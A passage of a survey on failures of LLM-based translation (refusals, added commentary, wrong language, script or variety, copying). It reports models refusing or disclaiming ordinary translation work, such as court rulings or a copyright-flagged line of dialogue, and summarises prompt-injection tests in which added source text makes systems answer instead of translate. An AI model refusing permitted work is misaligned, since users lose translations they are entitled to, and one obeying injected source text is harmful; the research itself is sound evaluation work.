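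In one case, Claude 3.5 received a line of story dialogue in which a character swears about alarm clocks. It replied in German that it couldn't translate direct quotations or song lyrics because they might be under copyright, and offered a paraphrase. Gemini received an empty HTML element and explained in Japanese what the code does. Both replies were in the target language, so checking the output's language would not have caught them.

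Social media posts accounted for 68% of refusals, transcribed speech for 18%, literary texts for 11% and news for 3%. This is a reason to be careful with refusal rates from clean test sets. *MultiSlav* (2025) counted empty responses on Wikipedia-style sentences and found rates of 0.55% for GPT-3.5 and 0.12% for Google's PaLM 2. All the sentences that got empty responses involved subjects such as drugs, explosives, sexual content or killing. One English sentence about an apartment that exploded was translated correctly into Polish, but the safety filter blocked the translation into Czech.

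Refusals also affect which system looks best. Briakou and colleagues removed every source segment on which any of the eight models had refused, commented or given alternatives. This removed 5% to 13% of the segments, depending on the language pair. On MetricX, Gemini 1.5 Pro was then in the top group for six of the eight pairs, up from two. In the human MQM scores for German, where lower is better, Gemini improved from 2.20 to 1.36 and Claude from 2.28 to 1.56, which brought both level with GPT-4, whose score stayed at about 1.6.

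Briakou and colleagues conclude that current evaluation penalises talkative models unfairly. That seems right when a model adds a note to a good translation, but a refusal leaves the user with no translation and deserves a low score. The removed segments include those the talkative models handled worst, so their scores were bound to improve. (The researchers work at Google, which makes Gemini.) The filtered ranking is useful for showing how well the models translate when they do translate, but it leaves out the refusals that users also get.

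### Refusal rates since 2024

Models still refuse some translation requests, though most recent figures come from open models and difficult texts. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025), the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 refused up to 8% of requests on two collections of user-written text. It refused more often when the prompt included translation guidelines, probably because they told it to preserve profanity. It refused no more than 4% on football tweets and on a set whose compilers had filtered out explicit posts.

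In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), researchers translated posts in many languages into English so that a single classifier could look for toxic ones. Even a low refusal rate does damage here, because the toxic posts are the ones that go missing. Llama 3 refused less in every language after fine-tuning on translation data.

*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent refusal rates. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court uses models on its own computers to draft translations, and criminal rulings describe violence and sexual abuse in detail. The researchers took 100 of the most severe passages from public rulings, prepared each in French, German, Italian and English, and asked five open models to translate them. They ran each request three times, and three other language models voted on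 whether the output was a refusal or contained a disclaimer.

| Model | Refused to translate | Translated with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.4% | 9.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.2% | 26.5% |
| Apertus 70B | 0.2% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Gemma 4 almost never refused to translate, but it attached a warning to more than a quarter of its translations, which counting only refusals would not reveal. These warnings are a real fault in translations for a court, because a comment on how terrible the events are could seem like an attempt to influence the reader.

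Refusals also depended on language. For the same passages, Llama refused 13.6% of the time when translating into French and 1.9% when translating into German. Llama and GPT-OSS both refused more often when the instruction was in the source language than when it was in the target language. Wuhrmann and colleagues attribute 27% of the variation to random sampling, so a request that is refused once could succeed the next time, and retrying is a sensible first response.

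These rates are for some of the worst texts a translator might meet, and ordinary documents should trigger far fewer refusals. The study doesn't give rates for the leading closed models. But while building their test, the researchers found that most mainstream models refused to translate some of the passages, so they used Grok 4.3 because its safeguards are weak. *HealMed* (2026) reports refusals on a different task with much milder material, answering medical questions in nine languages. In 3,600 responses each, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash never refused.

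These refusals, like Llama 2 Chat's apology, come from safety training. A model that refuses to translate a description of abuse has evidently identified the subject of the source text.

### Are notes and alternatives errors?

Of the outputs that Briakou and colleagues flagged for commentary, 83% gave more than one translation. This usually happened when the source was short and had little context. For "more miniature stuff", Gemini offered "Miniaturkram" and "Miniatursachen" and explained that the first is more colloquial. A human translator given only those three words might well do the same.

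Whether extra text is an error depends on how the output is used. Someone chatting with a model can choose between two options, but a program that puts the output straight into subtitles or a web page can't, and viewers would see the explanation. The WMT human evaluation treated the outputs as finished translations, and its annotators marked the extra text inconsistently, as an addition, an omission or a non-translation, with penalties from 5 to 25 points.

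In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, Vasileva and Sim (2026), who work at the commercial translation company Language Weaver, class both refusals and explanatory notes as technically incorrect. In one of their examples, a model asked to translate "1/3" into Japanese replied that a fraction needs no translation, then gave a way to write it out in Japanese anyway. They say an opening phrase such as "Sure! Here is a possible translation" lowers quality but is not a critical error.

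Notes can also carry information that the translation needs. In a translation into German, Claude 3.5 changed the price of a budget-friendly model from $699 to €699 and added a note saying it had changed the currency sign. The price is wrong because the amount was not converted. A reader can correct it with the help of the note, but a program that strips notes leaves the error unmarked.

Whether a note counts as overgeneration should depend on the request. If the user asked for the translation alone, any note is overgeneration, however helpful, but two options and a comment are a good answer to a user who asked how to say something in German. Briakou and colleagues found that instructing the model to give only the translation works quite well against commentary, though it won't necessarily prevent refusals.

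### Replying to the text

Zhang and colleagues described a "prompt trap", in which template phrases stay untranslated when they occur inside the source. This can happen because nothing in a base model's input marks where the template ends and the source begins. For example, a manual for translation software that is being translated into German might contain the line "Translate from English to German", which looks much more like part of the template than like text to translate.

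For a base model, the demonstrations do more than the wording to set the task. In *Multilingual Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (2023), XGLM still produced decent translations when the template joined each sentence to its translation with the words "can be summarized as". Later models can also infer the task from a garbled instruction. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) scrambled the spelling of the instruction until people could hardly read it. The models sometimes returned error messages or requests for clarification, but they often translated the sentence anyway.

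Models are more easily distracted from translating when the source text looks like a request. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*, asked six models to translate texts that were themselves tasks, such as maths problems or passages ending in a question. A correct output is the same task in the target language. GPT-4o, acting as judge, accepted 52.6% of the outputs on average.

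Results varied greatly with the type of text. GPT-4o, also one of the models tested, correctly translated 96% of the maths problems and 77% of the requests for computer code, but only 7% of the passages that ended in a question. The researchers checked by hand and found that most failures on these passages were attempts to answer the question. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 31% for passages of about 360 tokens to 2% for those of about 3,000. The researchers suggest this is because a longer passage puts more distance between the instruction and the question.

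Hwang and colleagues found that telling Llama 3.1 70B to treat any question in the input as plain text helped a little, but its success rate on the question passages still reached only 13%. Moving the translation instruction to the end, closer to the question, generally made results worse. Llama's success rate on requests to write code, for example, fell from 82% to 8%.

Short questions cause much less trouble. Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024), in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, sent single questions to the systems in the 2024 WMT task. The general language models had demonstrations in their prompts, and a GPT-4o mini judge counted 92% of their outputs as translations and 6% as answers. The answer rate was nearly the same for every type of system, including a group with many encoder-decoder models. Those models have no training in answering questions,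 so part of the 6% is probably judging error.

Miceli-Barone and Sun then added text to each source telling the system to answer the question instead of translating it. With the simplest version, the general models answered 46% of the time, language models fine-tuned for translation 26%, and commercial online translators 14%. More elaborate versions led to more outputs that were neither a translation nor an answer. Systems that translated well without the added text also tended to resist it better, but the relation was weak.

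Small models may stray from the task even when the source contains no request. In *ChiKhaPo* (2025), a benchmark of word knowledge in many languages, models asked to translate a sentence often gave background on its subject. The researchers had to reword their prompts, differently for different models, to make clear that they wanted a translation.

### Features that start a translation

If a model can translate but sometimes doesn't start, something inside it may correspond to starting. In *Finding the Translation Switch*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for this in Gemma 2, mainly in its 2-billion-parameter instruction-tuned version. At each layer, this model represents a token as a list of 2,304 numbers, which are hard to interpret individually. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts this list into a longer one, here 16,384 numbers, nearly all of them zero for any given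 token. Each position in the longer list is called a feature, and researchers hope each feature stands for something recognisable.

Wu and colleagues narrowed the features down in three steps, using 98 English sentences with Chinese translations.

1. They kept features that were active in at least 60% of the prompts at one or more of three places: the last token of the source, the name of the target language, and the last token of the prompt. This left 1,004 candidates.
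2. For each candidate they forced the feature to a high value and recorded how the model's internal state would change. The result is a vector, or arrow, showing the direction in which that feature pushes the model.
3. They kept the features whose arrows pointed almost the same way, which cut the 1,004 to 45.

The measure of agreement in the last step is ρ = λ_max(UᵀU / n), where U is a table whose n rows are the arrows, scaled to length one, and λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. ρ is the share of the variation that a single direction can account for. It is 1 if all the arrows are parallel and 1/n if they are all at right angles to each other. Wu and colleagues required ρ to be more than 0.95.

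They then tested whether the features affect translation by changing them while the model translated about 900 other sentences. Switching off the well-aligned features in layer 25 raised the rate of failed English–Chinese translations by 47.99 percentage points, while switching off poorly aligned features made almost no difference. Doubling the activity of a single feature in layer 12 cut the failure rate from 19.15% to 10.42%. They had found that feature using only Chinese data, but doubling its activity also reduced failures for other target languages, from 30.76% to 17.89% for Japanese and from 42.48% to 29.47% for Arabic.

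Wu and colleagues define hallucination as any output that a judge model labels unfaithful. This includes wrong-language text, empty outputs and refusals as well as invented content, and they count repeating the source as a refusal. The broad definition fits what the features seem to do. The COMET score fell by only 8.49 when failures rose by 48 points, so either many of the extra failures were mild or COMET didn't detect them.

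With the feature turned up, the model more often opened its output with a label such as "Translation:" or the name of the target language. For Arabic, the share of outputs with such a label rose from 46.4% to 77.1%. The researchers think that writing the label commits the model to the task. By the strict standard for commercial translation, the label is a small case of overgeneration. The intervention therefore partly replaces a serious failure with a trivial one, since a program can delete the label.

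Changing features during every translation is too slow for practical use, so Wu and colleagues used them to choose training data. Fine-tuning the small Gemma on 20,000 randomly chosen translation pairs reduced its failures from 19.15% to 3.62%. Fine-tuning it on 20,000 high-quality pairs on which the start features had been weakest reduced them to 0.90%. Choosing data with the same features also worked for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, but it was no better than random choice for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where fine-tuning on random pairs reduced failures from 10% to 0.2%.

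## Output in the wrong language, script or variety

A model that has started to translate can still produce off-target output. It may repeat the source sentence, translate it well into the wrong language, or write text that looks right to non-native speakers but odd to native speakers.

### What counts as off-target

A model can translate into the wrong language, such as French when the user asked for Turkish. It can also use the right language in the wrong script. Serbian has a Cyrillic and a Latin alphabet, and Chinese readers use traditional characters in Taiwan and Hong Kong but simplified ones in mainland China. Even when the language and script are right, the model can use the wrong regional variety. A bus is an *autocarro* in Portugal and an *ônibus* in Brazil, and European and Brazilian Portuguese also differ in grammar and forms of address.

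Some of these faults are much easier to repair than others. The letters of the two Serbian alphabets correspond directly, so a simple program can convert one into the other. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) uses this kind of conversion to build its test sentences. Converting simplified Chinese to traditional takes a little more care, because the simplified character 发, for example, stands for two traditional ones, 發 ("send out") and 髮 ("hair"). A conversion table can't turn Brazilian Portuguese into European Portuguese, and a sentence in the wrong language needs translating again.

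The language of some outputs is hard to identify. "Jeg har en hund" means "I have a dog" in both Danish and Norwegian, so the sentence alone doesn't show which language the model wrote. "Angela Merkel, Berlin" is the same in English and German, so a correct translation from English to German copies the source. A language identification program may still label it English and report an error. Counts of output in the wrong language therefore include some false alarms, probably more of them among short sentences.

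The request may also be vague. If a user asks only for "Portuguese", neither the European nor the Brazilian variety is strictly wrong, though a reader in Lisbon may not want the Brazilian one. Systems then use a default, such as Cyrillic for Serbian in Google Translate's programming interface. *OLA* (2026), a study of which language models reply in, uses "off-target translation" for a model that misses an explicitly named language, and treats separately the cases where the model has to infer the language from context. The same distinction makes sense for scripts and varieties. A rate of "wrong" Portuguese is hard to interpret unless the request or the demonstrations made clear which variety the user wanted.

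### What one demonstration changes

Bawden and Yvon counted wrong-language outputs from BLOOM, an open base model released in 2022. They had it translate news sentences, then cut off any text that ran on past the translation and ran a language identifier on what remained.

| Direction | Wrong language, no demonstration | Wrong language, one demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| English to Hindi | 509 of 2,507 (476 in English) | 76 (48 in English) |
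| Hindi to English | 38 of 2,507 (29 in Hindi) | 8 (2 in Hindi) |
| English to French | 189 of 3,003 (181 in English) | 44 (32 in English) |
| French to English | 49 of 3,003 (47 in French) | 24 (22 in French) |

Without a demonstration, a fifth of the outputs that should have been in Hindi were not, and nearly all of those were in English. One demonstration cut the share to 3% by stopping the model from staying in the source language. The number of outputs in a third language barely changed, from 52 across the four directions without a demonstration to 48 with one. These are so few that the language identifier may have misclassified many of them.

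The wording of a zero-shot prompt made an even larger difference. The counts above come from a prompt that ends with the label "Hindi:" or "French:", just before the translation. Bawden and Yvon also tried the question "What is the Hindi translation of the sentence: …?", which names the language just as clearly but puts the English sentence last. Only 10 outputs were then in Hindi. When the question asked for French, about half the outputs were not in French. More English is a natural continuation of an English question that ends with an English sentence.

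Demonstrations can also get a model to write in the right script, as they did for GLM-130B, which produced garbled traditional Chinese without them. Zhang and colleagues found that its translation from German into Chinese scored 2.80 on COMET with no demonstration and 47.23 with one. From Chinese into German, one demonstration raised the score only from 10.05 to 11.75.

The label "Chinese:" doesn't specify a script, but a demonstration in simplified characters shows the model which one to use. That probably explains much of the difference between the two directions. Part of the gain therefore came from matching the simplified references. A reader in Taiwan might have preferred the outputs in traditional characters, though the garbage outputs would have been useless to any reader.

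### Why English is the easy target

Llama 2, a model from 2023, produced the wrong language much more often when translating from English into German or Chinese than in the opposite direction. In *Mitigating the Language Mismatch and Repetition Issues in LLM-based Machine Translation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) gave the 7-billion-parameter base version a zero-shot prompt with only language labels. The output was in the wrong language for 45% of sentences from English into German and 33% from English into Chinese, compared with 2% from German into English and 5% from Chinese into English.

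Even the 2% may be too high, because some of the outputs that Wang and colleagues flagged as not being English were probably English sentences that the identifier mislabelled. Those outputs scored 23.23 BLEU against English references, which German text could hardly do. The flagged outputs from English into German scored only 1.65.

A model may produce the wrong language because it stays in the language of the source, or because it falls back on the language it has seen most, which for Llama 2 was English. Both tendencies favour English in translation from English into German, but they conflict from German into English. If staying in the source language were the stronger tendency, we'd expect a lot of German output in that second direction. There was very little, so the tendency towards English seems to matter more.

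BLOOM's rates fit this account. Its training text was 30% English, 12.9% French and 0.7% Hindi. Without demonstrations, it failed to produce the target language about 1.5% of the time when translating into English, 6% into French and 20% into Hindi. The pattern is suggestive at best, because it covers only three target languages and models do worse at almost everything in languages where they have less data.

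Evidence from the models' intermediate layers supports this. In the single-word tests by Bafna and colleagues, more than 91% of the words that were correct in the output had already appeared at an earlier layer in a language other than the target. The target language usually appears late, and for well-supported targets it replaced the other languages over the last layers. When the target is English, the most common language in the middle layers, the model often doesn't need to switch languages, so it can't fail at that step.

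### Editing the switch

If particular parts of a model control the output language, adjusting them might remove the error without any demonstrations. Wang and colleagues tried this on Llama 2, looking mainly at its attention heads, small units that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 1,024 of these heads, and they picked out the ones that matter for translation.

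1. They ran the model on prompts with ten demonstrations and recorded each head's average output.
2. They built spoiled prompts, in which each source sentence stood beside the translation of a different one. These lower the probability that the model gives to the correct translation.
3. While the model processed a spoiled prompt, they replaced one head's output with the average from step 1 and measured how much of the lost probability came back.

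For a head h with average output h̄, the score is the mean over many prompts of

p(correct translation | spoiled prompt, h replaced by h̄) − p(correct translation | spoiled prompt)

Wang and colleagues summed the average outputs of the 32 best attention heads into a single vector, which they added to the model's internal state at layer 11 whenever it translated. The vector is meant to carry the information the ten demonstrations would have given the model.

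For Chinese into English, this cut wrong-language output by 73%, but BLEU fell by 37%. When the prompt contained one demonstration, the vector lowered BLEU by 23% and raised the rate at which the model repeated the same string until it reached the length limit from 0.35% to about 2%. The chosen heads evidently do more than select a language.

A gentler edit changed the activity of neurons, the units in the layers between the attention layers. The researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to the probability of a correct next word and doubled the activity of the top five. Wrong-language output fell by 19%, and BLEU fell by 4%.

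They then looked for heads that matter for every language pair. The twelve best heads for English into German also reduced the error in the other three directions, far more than twelve randomly chosen heads did. So they repeated the search separately for each direction, kept only the heads found in all of them, and spread the vector over those heads instead of adding it at one layer. For English into German, the new edit raised BLEU by 77%, whereas the original had barely changed it.

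The table gives absolute rates, calculated from the percentage changes that Wang and colleagues report. It includes the rates with five ordinary demonstrations for comparison.

| Direction | Wrong language: unedited | Edited | Five demonstrations | BLEU: unedited | Edited | Five demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 45.2% | 6.3% | 3.6% | 12.6 | 22.3 | 25.4 |
| English to Chinese | 32.7% | 9.8% | 5.7% | 16.3 | 20.4 | 28.9 |
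| Chinese to English | 4.9% | 2.2% | 2.4% | 17.1 | 14.7 | 19.3 |
| German to English | 2.2% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 35.3 | 35.2 | 37.1 |

The edit helps a great deal where the error was common but does little good where it was rare, and it lowers the BLEU score for Chinese into English by 14%. Prompting with five demonstrations works better in almost every case and needs no access to the model's internals, so the edit's main advantage for a user is a shorter prompt. It is more interesting as evidence that a few heads, the same ones for several language pairs, strongly influence the output language.

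Wang and colleagues handled repetition in a similar way. They looked for neurons that contribute strongly when the model writes a string for the second time but not the first, and set their activity to zero. Doing this only to the neurons common to all four translation directions cut repetition by 19% to 39% and changed BLEU by less than 1%. With one demonstration in the prompt, though, the repetition rate was never above 1.5% even before the change. Repetition is very damaging when it does occur. For English into Chinese, repetitive outputs scored 2.08 BLEU, while outputs with neither repetition nor the wrong language scored 29.47.

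### Badly written instructions

An instruction-tuned model takes the target language from the request itself, so a damaged request should make off-target output more common.

*How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) tested how imperfect English in the prompt affects translation by six instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1. The models translated 500 passages for each of three language pairs, with four prompts that teams had used in the 2024 WMT task. The researchers added varying amounts of misspellings, phonetic spellings, clumsy phrasing, casual phrasing or random letters to the instruction, but left the language names and source text unchanged.

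With heavily damaged instructions, every model produced fewer outputs in the requested language for every language pair, even though the name of that language was still fully legible. The damage mostly affected whether a model followed the request. When the models did translate, the translations stayed fairly stable. Spelling errors lowered scores more than clumsy or simplified English, which sometimes raised them.

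The choice of prompt mattered more than most realistic mistakes in it. One of the four clean prompts worked best for Qwen2.5 and EuroLLM, a model for European languages, but caused Gemini to write more off-target text than the other three did. TowerInstruct, a model tuned for translation, often wrote in other languages when asked to translate Czech into Ukrainian, even with a clean prompt. It doesn't officially support either language. A user who can't read the target language may not notice a translation into a closely related one, such as Russian instead of Ukrainian, and COMET may score it highly too.

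### When nearly every output misses

The highest recorded off-target rates come from language models that were trained further for translation. In *Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation*, Liu, Ghosh and Jiang (2025) had eight systems translate English sentences into seven languages. Most of the sentences contained idioms or phrasal verbs, such as "spill the beans". They used a language identifier to check the outputs and excluded as invalid any that were not in the target language.

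LLaMAX3-Alpaca, an 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3, produced invalid output for 99.89% of sentences when translating into Turkish and 99.80% when translating into Japanese. GemmaX2, a 9-billion-parameter model built on Google's Gemma 2, did so for 79% of sentences into Japanese, 76% into Czech, 75% into Turkish and 53% into Spanish. Many invalid outputs were copies of the English source. GemmaX2 also translated one sentence, about the Home Office, accurately into French instead of Turkish.

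LLaMAX appears unable to write Turkish at all, which is hard to reconcile with its training. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (*LLaMAX*, 2024) trained it on text in all 102 languages of a standard test set, including Turkish and Japanese. It averaged 22.77 BLEU when translating from English into the other languages, compared with 17.23 for a Llama 3 model that had only the instruction tuning. BLEU gives almost no credit to text in the wrong language, so LLaMAX can't have written in the wrong language for many of the targets in that test. But the average covers about a hundred languages, so it would drop by only about half a point if the model failed completely on two of them.

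GemmaX2 has also done well in other evaluations. Cui, Gao and colleagues, who built it at Xiaomi, report in *Multilingual Machine Translation with Open Large Language Models at Practical Scale* (2025) that its quality is competitive with Google Translate and GPT-4 Turbo across 28 languages. In *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026), it scores 83.84 and 77.78 on two automatic measures for English into Czech, almost the same as Tower-Plus, a model of the same size (83.61 and 77.82). These scores are weaker evidence than BLEU scores would be, because some automatic measures do not detect output in the wrong language.

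The test sentences and the language identifier probably did not cause the invalid outputs, because five of the eight systems, including Google Translate and the dedicated translation model M2M-100, had no language in which more than 10% of outputs were invalid. A prompt that left out the target language can't fully explain them either. LLaMAX stayed under 10% for Spanish, Russian and Chinese, so it must have received the target language in some form in those cases.

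Liu and colleagues used the eighth system, a small encoder-decoder model from the Opus series, for English into Turkish, and 63% of its output was invalid. The model's name ends in "trk", the code for the whole Turkic family, which also includes Kazakh and Uzbek. Opus models that cover several languages normally need a tag in front of the source text to specify the target language. If the tag was missing, nothing in the input specified Turkish, which could explain the invalid output.

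Something similar may have happened to LLaMAX and GemmaX2. A model tuned on one prompt format can behave erratically with another, and this may affect some languages much more than others. The prompt that Liu and colleagues print is the one they used for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1. Running LLaMAX on the same sentences with several prompts would settle whether the prompt caused the failure. Until someone does, the set-up is a likelier cause than a model that knows no Turkish, and the 99.89% is best read as the failure rate of one model with one prompt.

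The invalid outputs also affected the ranking. After Liu and colleagues removed them, GemmaX2 ranked first of the eight systems on MetricX, but the researchers warn that its score isn't directly comparable with those of systems that failed less often.

### Scripts

Newer models still change script unexpectedly, as Gemini models did when drafting the Global PIQA test. Speech recognisers also do this. *Linear Script Representations in Speech Foundation Models Enable Zero-Shot Transliteration* (2026) studies transcripts that vary between Cyrillic and Latin for Serbian, and between traditional and simplified characters for Mandarin. The simplest remedy it tests is to place some text in the wanted script before the output. Demonstrations also steered GLM-130B to the wanted script.

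*The Latin Substrate* (2026) identifies a direction in a language model's internal state that switches the output from one script to another while largely preserving the meaning. Copying the activity of as few as five attention heads, all in late layers, from one run of the model into another was also enough to change the script. The same heads worked for unrelated languages and writing systems.

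Writing in a non-Latin script depended on a small, identifiable set of components, while the ability to write in Latin script was spread more widely through the model. This resembles the asymmetry between English and other target languages. If a non-Latin script needs a dedicated late step, that step can fail and leave the output in Latin letters, whereas no equally specific step could fail and produce Cyrillic. The experiments show how a script error could arise, but they don't measure how often one does in ordinary translation.

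### Regional varieties

Brazil has far more Portuguese speakers than Portugal and accounts for far more of the Portuguese text on the web. *ALBA* (2026), a benchmark for European Portuguese, notes that it is hard to get model output free of Brazilian influence even when the user writes in European Portuguese.

*P3B3* (Ferreira, Vieira et al., 2026) tested whether 20 models write Brazilian or European Portuguese. Two linguists wrote 74 short conversations in Portuguese, on subjects such as transport and shopping, that avoid any sign of either variety but invite answers in which the two differ. Each model answered three times, once with no variety named, once when asked for Brazilian Portuguese and once when asked for European. Gemini 3 Flash then rated each answer on a scale that runs, in the table, from 0 (fully Brazilian) to 100 (fully European). On a sample of 200 answers, its ratings agreed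 with those of two experts at least as well as the experts agreed with each other.

| Model | No variety named | Brazilian requested | European requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 10.4 | 7.9 | 32.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.3 | 6.7 | 67.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 35.1 | 12.2 | 86.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 49.2 | 7.3 | 98.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.7 | 4.1 | 99.8 |
| AMALIA 9B | 91.2 | 34.8 | 95.9 |

Most models wrote Brazilian Portuguese unless told otherwise. The stronger recent models were more mixed by default and followed requests for either Brazilian or European Portuguese almost perfectly. Gemini 3 Flash rated its own answers, but a separate classifier gave it 99.3 on requests for European Portuguese, so self-rating alone doesn't explain its high score. Small models have also improved quickly, with the score for European requests rising from 32.7 for Qwen3 8B to 86.1 for Qwen3.5 9B.

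AMALIA, which its developers trained specifically on European Portuguese, made the opposite mistake. When asked for Brazilian Portuguese, it gave the most European answers of any model, with a score of 34.8. This suggests that the bias comes from the training data, as does the behavior of Gervásio, a Llama model that its developers fine-tuned for European Portuguese. Gervásio still leaned heavily towards Brazilian when not told which variety to use, evidently because a little fine-tuning did not outweigh its earlier training.

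These are conversations, not translations, and the problem could be more or less common in translation. A source text limits what the model can say, but the model still has to choose between the European and Brazilian Portuguese words for "bus". Users of translation systems often can't choose the variety. *Tradutor* (2025), which describes a translation model for European Portuguese, notes that Google Translate had only recently added a separate European version and that the open system Argos Translate doesn't distinguish the varieties.

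Ferreira and colleagues also tracked the scores turn by turn in conversations that asked for European Portuguese only at the start. Models whose first answers were strongly European generally stayed that way, except Llama, while those whose first answers were less strongly European drifted towards Brazilian Portuguese. It therefore makes sense to repeat the request in each message when translating a long document over several messages.

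The two linguists read a sample of the answers to requests for European Portuguese and found that the weaker models often mixed Brazilian grammar with some European vocabulary. A single score per answer doesn't capture this well, because an answer rated 50 might suit readers in both Portugal and Brazil, or it might mix features specific to each variety.

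## Copied phrases and mixed languages

An output can be almost entirely in the right language and still contain words from another, as when GLM-130B left the name of a Chinese office untranslated in its English sentence about antelopes. This can happen through copying, where the model reproduces text from its prompt that it should have translated or left out, or through code-switching, where it writes a word from another language that doesn't appear in the prompt. Linguists also use "code-switching" for the way bilingual people mix languages on purpose, so researchers who study chatbots usually call the unwanted kind "language confusion".

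### Two questions about a foreign word

We can tell the faults apart by asking whether the foreign text is in the prompt and whether a competent translator would have kept it. Suppose the prompt contains one demonstration, "Guten Morgen" translated as "Good morning", followed by the German sentence to translate, "Der Spiegel berichtet, dass das Update den Bahnverkehr lahmgelegt hat". This sentence means that the news magazine Der Spiegel reports that the update has brought rail traffic to a standstill.

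| Output | Is the suspect text in the prompt? | Would a translator keep it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Der Spiegel reports that the update has brought rail traffic to a standstill." | Yes: "Der Spiegel", "update" | Yes | Correct |
| "Der Spiegel reports that the update has brought Bahnverkehr to a standstill." | Yes: "Bahnverkehr" | No | Copying |
| "Der Spiegel reports that the update has brought le trafic ferroviaire to a standstill." | No | No | Code-switching |
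| The German sentence, unchanged | Yes | No | Copying, and off-target |
| "Good morning." | Yes, in the demonstration | No | Copying |

If a model wrongly copies "Good morning" from its prompt into a translation, a check on the output's language would miss the error because the phrase is English. But good translation also requires some copying. For example, translating the name of the German magazine Der Spiegel literally produces "The Mirror reports", which refers to a British newspaper instead.

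Names, web addresses and computer code normally stay untranslated. Conventions for titles vary. Der Spiegel keeps its German name in English, but Thomas Mann's *Der Zauberberg* becomes *The Magic Mountain*. Loanwords are harder to judge. In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026), annotators read French sentences that a model had deliberately mixed with English. They found most of the mixing unnatural, but accepted words that French speakers already use, such as "crash" and "update", and terms with no good French equivalent, such as "float glass".

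Sometimes the output alone doesn't show whether a model copied a word from the source or switched languages. *Language Confusion Gate* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a Korean sentence about police entering a prison yard, in which the English word "yard" appears with a Korean ending. If the source was English, the model may have copied the word or switched to its strongest language. A Chinese character in the same output would more clearly be a language switch, because an English prompt contains none to copy.

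Invented languages remove most of this ambiguity. In *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026) generated pairs of made-up languages and gave models the grammar and word list but no example translations. GPT-5 left the source word "nnofgonpaneh" in an output that should have been entirely in Cyrillic script, and it put "the" in the middle of a made-up sentence in another. Its most frequent errors included unchanged source words, wrong target words and missing target words, while English words appeared only occasionally.

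A match with a common word in the instructions is weak evidence of copying, since an English instruction probably contains "the" as well. The first check should therefore be against the source and the demonstrations.

### What models copy

Alves, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Llama, Meta's open model of early 2023, on translation. Their paper, *Steering Large Language Models for Machine Translation with Finetuning and In-Context Learning*, includes outputs that show different kinds of copying.

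Some copies are whole sentences. Asked to translate the customer-service message "May i know the class you're referring to please" into Portuguese, the model returned it unchanged, lower-case "i" included. With five demonstrations in the prompt, it wrote a clumsy Portuguese sentence. In a similar failure, the model translated in the wrong direction. An English message contained a German product description, "Pendelleuchte, Messing und mehrfarbiges Glas". Asked to translate the message into German, the model kept the English and translated the German words into English.

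Others are single phrases. A zero-shot translation of a German legal text defined genetically modified feed as "feed containing GVO, derived from GVO or produced from GVO", keeping the German abbreviation instead of the English "GMO". A reader who knows no German may not notice the error, because an abbreviation looks like a name. Demonstrations from the same field fixed this error too.

A model can also output text from a demonstration instead of a translation. One source sentence reported increasing racist abuse of Chinese people and other Asians in Britain and the United States. The model translated it adequately into Portuguese without demonstrations, but with them it wrote that on 6 April the holidays had been extended in Turkmenistan's secondary schools. Alves and colleagues don't print the demonstrations, but the sentence probably came from one, since the test texts were about Covid-19.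 Otherwise, the model hallucinated it. Telling the two apart requires the full prompt, which is a good reason to save prompts along with outputs.

### Repeating what came next last time

Copying is often the right prediction. Once an article has mentioned "Hoh Xil", a second "Hoh" will almost certainly be followed by "Xil". Models learn to exploit this with attention heads called induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes how these heads predict token B after token A if B followed A earlier in the text.

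It takes two heads in different layers:

1. At every position, a head in an earlier layer records which token came just before. The position of "Xil" now carries the information "preceded by Hoh".
2. When "Hoh" appears again, a head in a later layer looks back for a position marked "preceded by Hoh", and finds "Xil".
3. That second head raises the probability of "Xil" as the next token.

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer would not be enough because the earlier "Xil" and the later "Hoh" at first share no information.

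In small models that consist only of attention layers, removing the induction heads makes the model worse at learning from the prompt. The heads also appear abruptly during training, just as that ability improves sharply. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the mechanism is more complicated in large models, but the core principle is the same.

The literal rule, which repeats whatever followed the same text earlier, works badly in a few-shot translation prompt. If "Good morning" followed the label "English:" in a demonstration, the rule predicts "Good morning" again after the next "English:". Demonstrations are useful because of a looser pattern, in which a sentence and a label are followed by a translation of that sentence. The literal rule can also cause copying from the source. If the source contains "Der Spiegel berichtet" and the output begins with "Der",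 the rule correctly predicts "Spiegel" but then predicts "berichtet", and each copied word makes the next one more likely. That would explain why copies often run to whole names or sentences.

None of these studies tested copying in translation, so this account is only plausible. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) also describes copy-suppression heads, which counteract copying by lowering the probability of words that simple copying would repeat, such as a second "love" after "All's fair in love and".

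### Training with demonstrations in the prompt

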